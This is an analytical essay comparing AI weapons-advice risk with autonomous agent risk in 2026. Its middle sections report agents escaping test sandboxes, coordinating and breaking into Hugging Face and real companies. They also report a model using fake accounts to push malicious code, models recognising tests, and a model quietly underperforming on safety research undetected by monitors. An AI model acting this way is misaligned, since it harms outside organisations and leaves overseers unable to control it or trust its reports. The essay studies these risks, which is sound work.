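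### Openly released models

Safeguards on a company's own service do little about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers cannot monitor how people use them or ban an account. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones.

Some open models may have gained part of their ability from closed ones. Anthropic says that laboratories in China have covertly trained their own systems on Claude's answers, a practice it calls illicit distillation. In Anthropic's own research, a model trained this way could gain dangerous biological abilities even when the answers contained little biology, and Claude's safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping the practice, but the finding makes sense if a model's usefulness in biology depends largely on general reasoning ability.

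Testing of open models has also been limited. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, six developers had no human uplift trial, and three of them (DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI) had released models openly. Trials of closed models can partly fill this gap, since they indicate what open models will soon be able to do. But these trials have to be quick, because by the time a long one like Active Site's has results, open models may be much closer in ability to the closed models it tested.

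Safeguards on the leading models can delay access to a given level of help, but they cannot prevent it once an open model reaches the same level. It is therefore hard to judge from those safeguards alone whether advice reaches people who would misuse it. A delay of several months is still valuable if governments use it to strengthen defences that do not depend on the model, such as screening DNA orders.

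## How autonomous agent risk compares in 2026

Autonomous agents have improved a great deal since 2025, and in 2026 some of them attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. The argument for treating expert-level advice as the greater near-term concern assumes that agents cannot yet do comparable harm. That was easier to believe from 2023 to 2025, when agents failed at most work that would take a skilled person more than a few hours.

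### How long a task agents can finish

The best-known measure of agents' ability is METR's 50% time horizon, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks, gave models the same tasks, and estimated the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

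In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Late that year, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to nearly six hours. METR considered the model low-risk both for automating AI research and for rogue replication, in which a model copies itself and runs outside human control. Either would probably take a skilled person weeks, so a system that usually failed at tasks that take a person a day was not an obvious threat.

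*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 197 days over its whole record and 131 days for models since 2023. Progress seems to have sped up, although the change of tasks may explain part of the difference.

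An even chance of success is a low standard for most work. If a model were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, its chance of finishing a task of t hours would be

0.5^(t/27).

It would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of nearly nine hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes. How much this unreliability matters depends on the type of harm. A hacker's agent that succeeds on one attempt in ten has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts. An agent working against its own developer may not get 20 attempts, because the first failure could expose it.

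The exact horizons are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time hardly changed. But a systematic error as large as the variation between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

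A more serious objection is that the tasks may not resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Models also remain weaker where success is hard to check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful.

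These are good reasons to doubt that agents can replace an office full of researchers, but weaker reasons to doubt what they can do in a cyberattack. Breaking into a computer is much like METR's tasks because it happens entirely in software and the agent can usually tell whether it has worked.

### Tendency and opportunity

An agent that is able to do serious damage may never do any. It also needs a tendency to act against what its developers and users want, and an opportunity to do damage that they cannot easily undo. A rough formula for the number of serious incidents in a year is

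N × o × t × c,

where N is the number of times people run agents, o is the share of runs in which serious damage is within reach, t is the chance that the agent then attempts something nobody intended, and c is the chance that it succeeds. Suppose, with invented figures, that people run agents a billion times a year, one run in 100,000 offers such an opportunity, the agent takes 1% of these opportunities, and 10% of its attempts succeed. The result is ten incidents a year. Raising the success rate to 50% would make it 50. Training that also cut the tendency to 0.1% would bring it back down to five.

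Time horizons bear mainly on c, but ability also affects opportunity, because people give better agents more important work and check it less. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that catastrophic sabotage would be very unlikely if people reviewed most of what its models did, and highly plausible if models routinely did major technical work with very little oversight. By August, according to The Next Web, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems. People or other safeguards may still check that code, but agents clearly have more opportunity than they did when they mostly failed.

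### The break-ins of 2026

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face combined ability, tendency and opportunity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of it to a research model the company never intended to release. OpenAI had given many copies of this model very hard hacking exercises, with reduced safeguards and no authorised internet access. The copies got out of their isolated environments, left messages for one another and divided up the work. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

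The agents were looking for answers to the exercises. There were 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the exercises mentioned in the agents' messages were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the required answer but carried on because they expected the grading program to require more. It did not, so the intrusion did not improve their scores. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but would serve the goal.

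Agents began leaving messages on 12 May, during training, and some first reached the internet on 26 May. An internal OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how far it went. The company's monitoring did not raise the decisive alarm until 19 July. OpenAI says that customer data and its products were unaffected. It also found that unauthorised communication became more common during one training run, which suggests that training strengthened the tendency.

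OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had ended in unauthorised access to real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected by mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 took data from a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, and 15 real systems ran it before the public repository removed it about an hour later. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped after identifying the target as real.

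In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had apparently mistaken the real systems for part of a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September. To test whether the models' stated beliefs explained their actions, Anthropic restarted runs from various points with altered evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the signs of a real target were stronger, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. The internal model continued the attack in most of the replays, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured finishing the task and had been reckless about harm.

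Such conduct occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But when Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The rates differ because few runs combine an accidental internet connection with a task that has no legitimate solution. A low average rate therefore gives little reassurance about an agent in an unusual situation, and people who rely on agents for long projects will sometimes create such situations unintentionally.

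Anthropic had already found a fourth incident, from January, when it widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. The wider search found no others as severe. Anthropic did not find a model pursuing goals beyond its task, coordinating with other agents or trying to hide what it had done in any of the four incidents. This is important evidence against the most alarming interpretation, that agents secretly pursue plans of their own. It is less reassuring about accidents, because a reckless agent can do great damage while pursuing an ordinary goal.

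### Better results in newer tests

More recent models have done better. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026). The rate for Opus 5.5 was 3.3%. If the tests predict behavior in ordinary use, the tendency fell by more than 90% within a few months, enough to offset a large gain in ability.

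Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. These included using fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better in later tests, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or greater awareness of being tested.

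The disagreement matters because models now suspect a test most of the time. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases. Suppose a model misbehaved 1.5% of the time when it suspected a test and 40% of the time when it did not. If it suspected a test in 96% of evaluations, evaluators would see misconduct in about 3% of them. If it suspected a test only 10% of the time in ordinary use, the misconduct rate there would be about 36%.

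A model that suspects it is in a simulation may also behave worse than it would in real use, if it treats simulations as harmless. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their environment was simulated. If the 3.1% figure is wrong, it is therefore hard to say whether it is too high or too low.

Another concern is conduct that leaves no obvious damage. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. An earlier model showed essentially no gap. The drop was associated with ethical doubts in the model's reasoning,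 and for some of the tasks an open refusal would arguably have been right. OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect the underperformance.

This result resembles a danger Anthropic listed in February, in which a model undermines safety research by quietly doing it badly. A researcher who sees a poor result may conclude that the idea was bad, abandon it and never learn that the model did the work badly. The harm from any one task is tiny, but it could add up if agents do much of the research meant to make later agents safe.

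### One developer's ratings

Anthropic rates both kinds of risk, so its reports allow a comparison in which the same company sets the scale.

| Threat | Rating in February 2026 | What had changed by August |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Anthropic corrected February's rating to low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Anthropic narrowed the capability threshold |
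| Sabotage by AI systems | Very low but not negligible | Anthropic raised the rating to low, under the new heading of misalignment in high-stakes settings |
| Automated research | Very low | Anthropic saw signs of acceleration |

In February, novel weapons had the highest rating, which somewhat supports putting dual-use knowledge first. Known weapons and sabotage had equal ratings both in February and after the August revisions.

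Anthropic revised the two ratings for different reasons. It raised the rating for misalignment because of the break-ins during cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low but raised it to reflect uncertainty. The rating for known weapons changed because the company discovered that its biological filters had not been running on its contractors' platforms, so its safeguards in February had been weaker than it believed. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* presented the new ratings as a sign of rising risk. That may be right for misalignment, but the correction for weapons concerned a risk that already existed in February.

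Two risks with the same likelihood label can differ in expected harm, which also depends on severity. In a hypothetical example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of an event that kills a million people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, while the same chance of an event that kills a billion amounts to a million. A company could reasonably call both chances low. The label may also cover a range of probabilities, so the true gap could be wider or narrower.

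Anthropic measures the harm from sabotage indirectly, by how much it would raise the chance of some other catastrophe. If sabotage raised that chance by half, the company would count the expected harm as half that of the catastrophe itself. Suppose the chance of a global catastrophe is 1% and successful sabotage would raise it to 1.5%. If the chance of successful sabotage is 2%, sabotage adds

0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001,

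or one chance in 10,000. The figure for known weapons has no such intermediate step, so the same word summarises two different calculations.

The ratings also describe the risk that remains after safeguards. Two risks with the same rating could differ greatly in size without safeguards, and the one that depends more on them might deserve more research. Ratings in different categories can be just as hard to compare when the labels differ. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, but each category has its own criteria, so the higher rating does not mean that a cyberattack would kill more people than a biological attack.

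METR, an outside reviewer, examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a no. Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report alone, but that later tests of the model had supported Anthropic's conclusion.

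In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further and argues that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

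Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help competitors. Reviewers had even less access to the evidence on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. METR has since begun a fuller investigation of the four cybersecurity incidents.

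### Attacks in which people direct agents

The most common serious harm from agents in late 2026 is probably cybercrime that a person initiates and an agent largely carries out. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that such attacks had risen markedly since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and the centre thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

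Tests suggest that stronger models could do much more. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026), the two OpenAI models attacked a well-protected simulated company network. Both succeeded without help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real attack would therefore be harder, though at $168 an attacker could afford to fail many times.

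Defenders can use the same ability. Anthropic says in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) that cyber defenders had directed Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. This reduces the harm only where someone also writes and installs the fixes, which takes longer than finding the flaws.

These attacks can fit on either side of the comparison. They are misuse, but they have become more dangerous mainly because agents can finish longer tasks. However they are classified, they provide little evidence about expert advice.

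### Agents in biology

Biology is moving in the same direction more slowly. Anthropic says Claude has designed new protein binders (small proteins that attach to a chosen target), a step in drug design that usually takes a specialist weeks or months per target. OpenAI has tested whether a model can run a simulated laboratory project for several weeks. AutoDNA, the system from Shanghai, already turns ordinary requests into physical experiments. Anthropic is also trying out a shared standard for agents that operate laboratory and factory equipment.

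An agent could make up for some of a novice's weaknesses. In the Active Site trial, many participants failed because they had chosen the wrong materials on a computer before the practical work began. An agent that did all the computer work would not depend on the novice to ask the right question or notice a bad answer. The novice would still have to handle the cells and samples, and no published trial shows how much using an agent this way would help.

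The distinction between advice and action is already hard to apply to some tests. In February 2026, Anthropic tested models that could operate a computer. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help to efforts to develop chemical weapons, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). A user who sought such help would be misusing the model, but Anthropic published the result in a report on sabotage because a model that gives this help has also failed to behave as its developer intended.

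### Does the comparison still favour advice?

The case for still ranking advice as the greater concern is now mostly about severity. The known break-ins exposed data and credentials, but there is no report that they killed anyone, and the organisations could repair their systems, whereas an epidemic could kill millions. The most worrying incidents also happened when companies had asked models to hack and reduced or switched off the usual safeguards. Agents that fail at open-ended research seem a long way from taking control of anything that people could not take back.

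Part of this case unfairly compares what agents have done with what advice might do. The one fatal bioterrorist attack that Olvera counts since the 1980s happened long before language models, so their advice has no record of causing mass deaths either. Righetti's estimate of 14,000 expected deaths a year comes from a model of future AI systems. A fair comparison would need a similar forecast for agents, and nobody has produced one from data of comparable quality.

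Those who think the ranking has reversed can point to the difference in direct evidence. The only large laboratory trial of language model advice found no clear benefit to novices, although the models were old and the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. Agents have broken into real organisations without being told to, and their developers noticed some of the break-ins only weeks or months later. Agents' abilities are also growing quickly. Misconduct by agents in safety research could also weaken the defences against every other danger from AI, including misuse.

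This is a strong argument that the original premise is out of date, at least in cybersecurity, but it does not establish that agents are now the larger catastrophic risk. For a reckless break-in to become a lasting loss of control, an agent would have to avoid detection and keep its access while people tried to stop it. Anthropic's argument in August began with the claim that its models were "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and its investigation of the break-ins found no attempt at concealment. OpenAI's result on safety research suggests that monitors can miss subtler misconduct, but an agent can do a task badly much more easily than it can evade a determined effort to stop it.

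Ranking advice against agents may also be a mistake. Both of Anthropic's August revisions followed configuration mistakes that went unnoticed for months, one in its biological filters and one in its test environments. Research on verifying that safeguards are running would have helped with both. Better monitoring of long tasks would also help with both agents used by criminals and agents that act recklessly.

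The overlap is far from complete. Teaching a model to respect the limits of its task does little good if a malicious user sets the task, and refusing requests about weapons would not have protected Hugging Face. The research methods also differ, since an uplift trial needs novices, a laboratory and many weeks, while a test of conduct needs realistic situations that a model does not recognise as a test. A developer can use the same monitoring systems for both problems but must still decide how much to spend on each kind of experiment.
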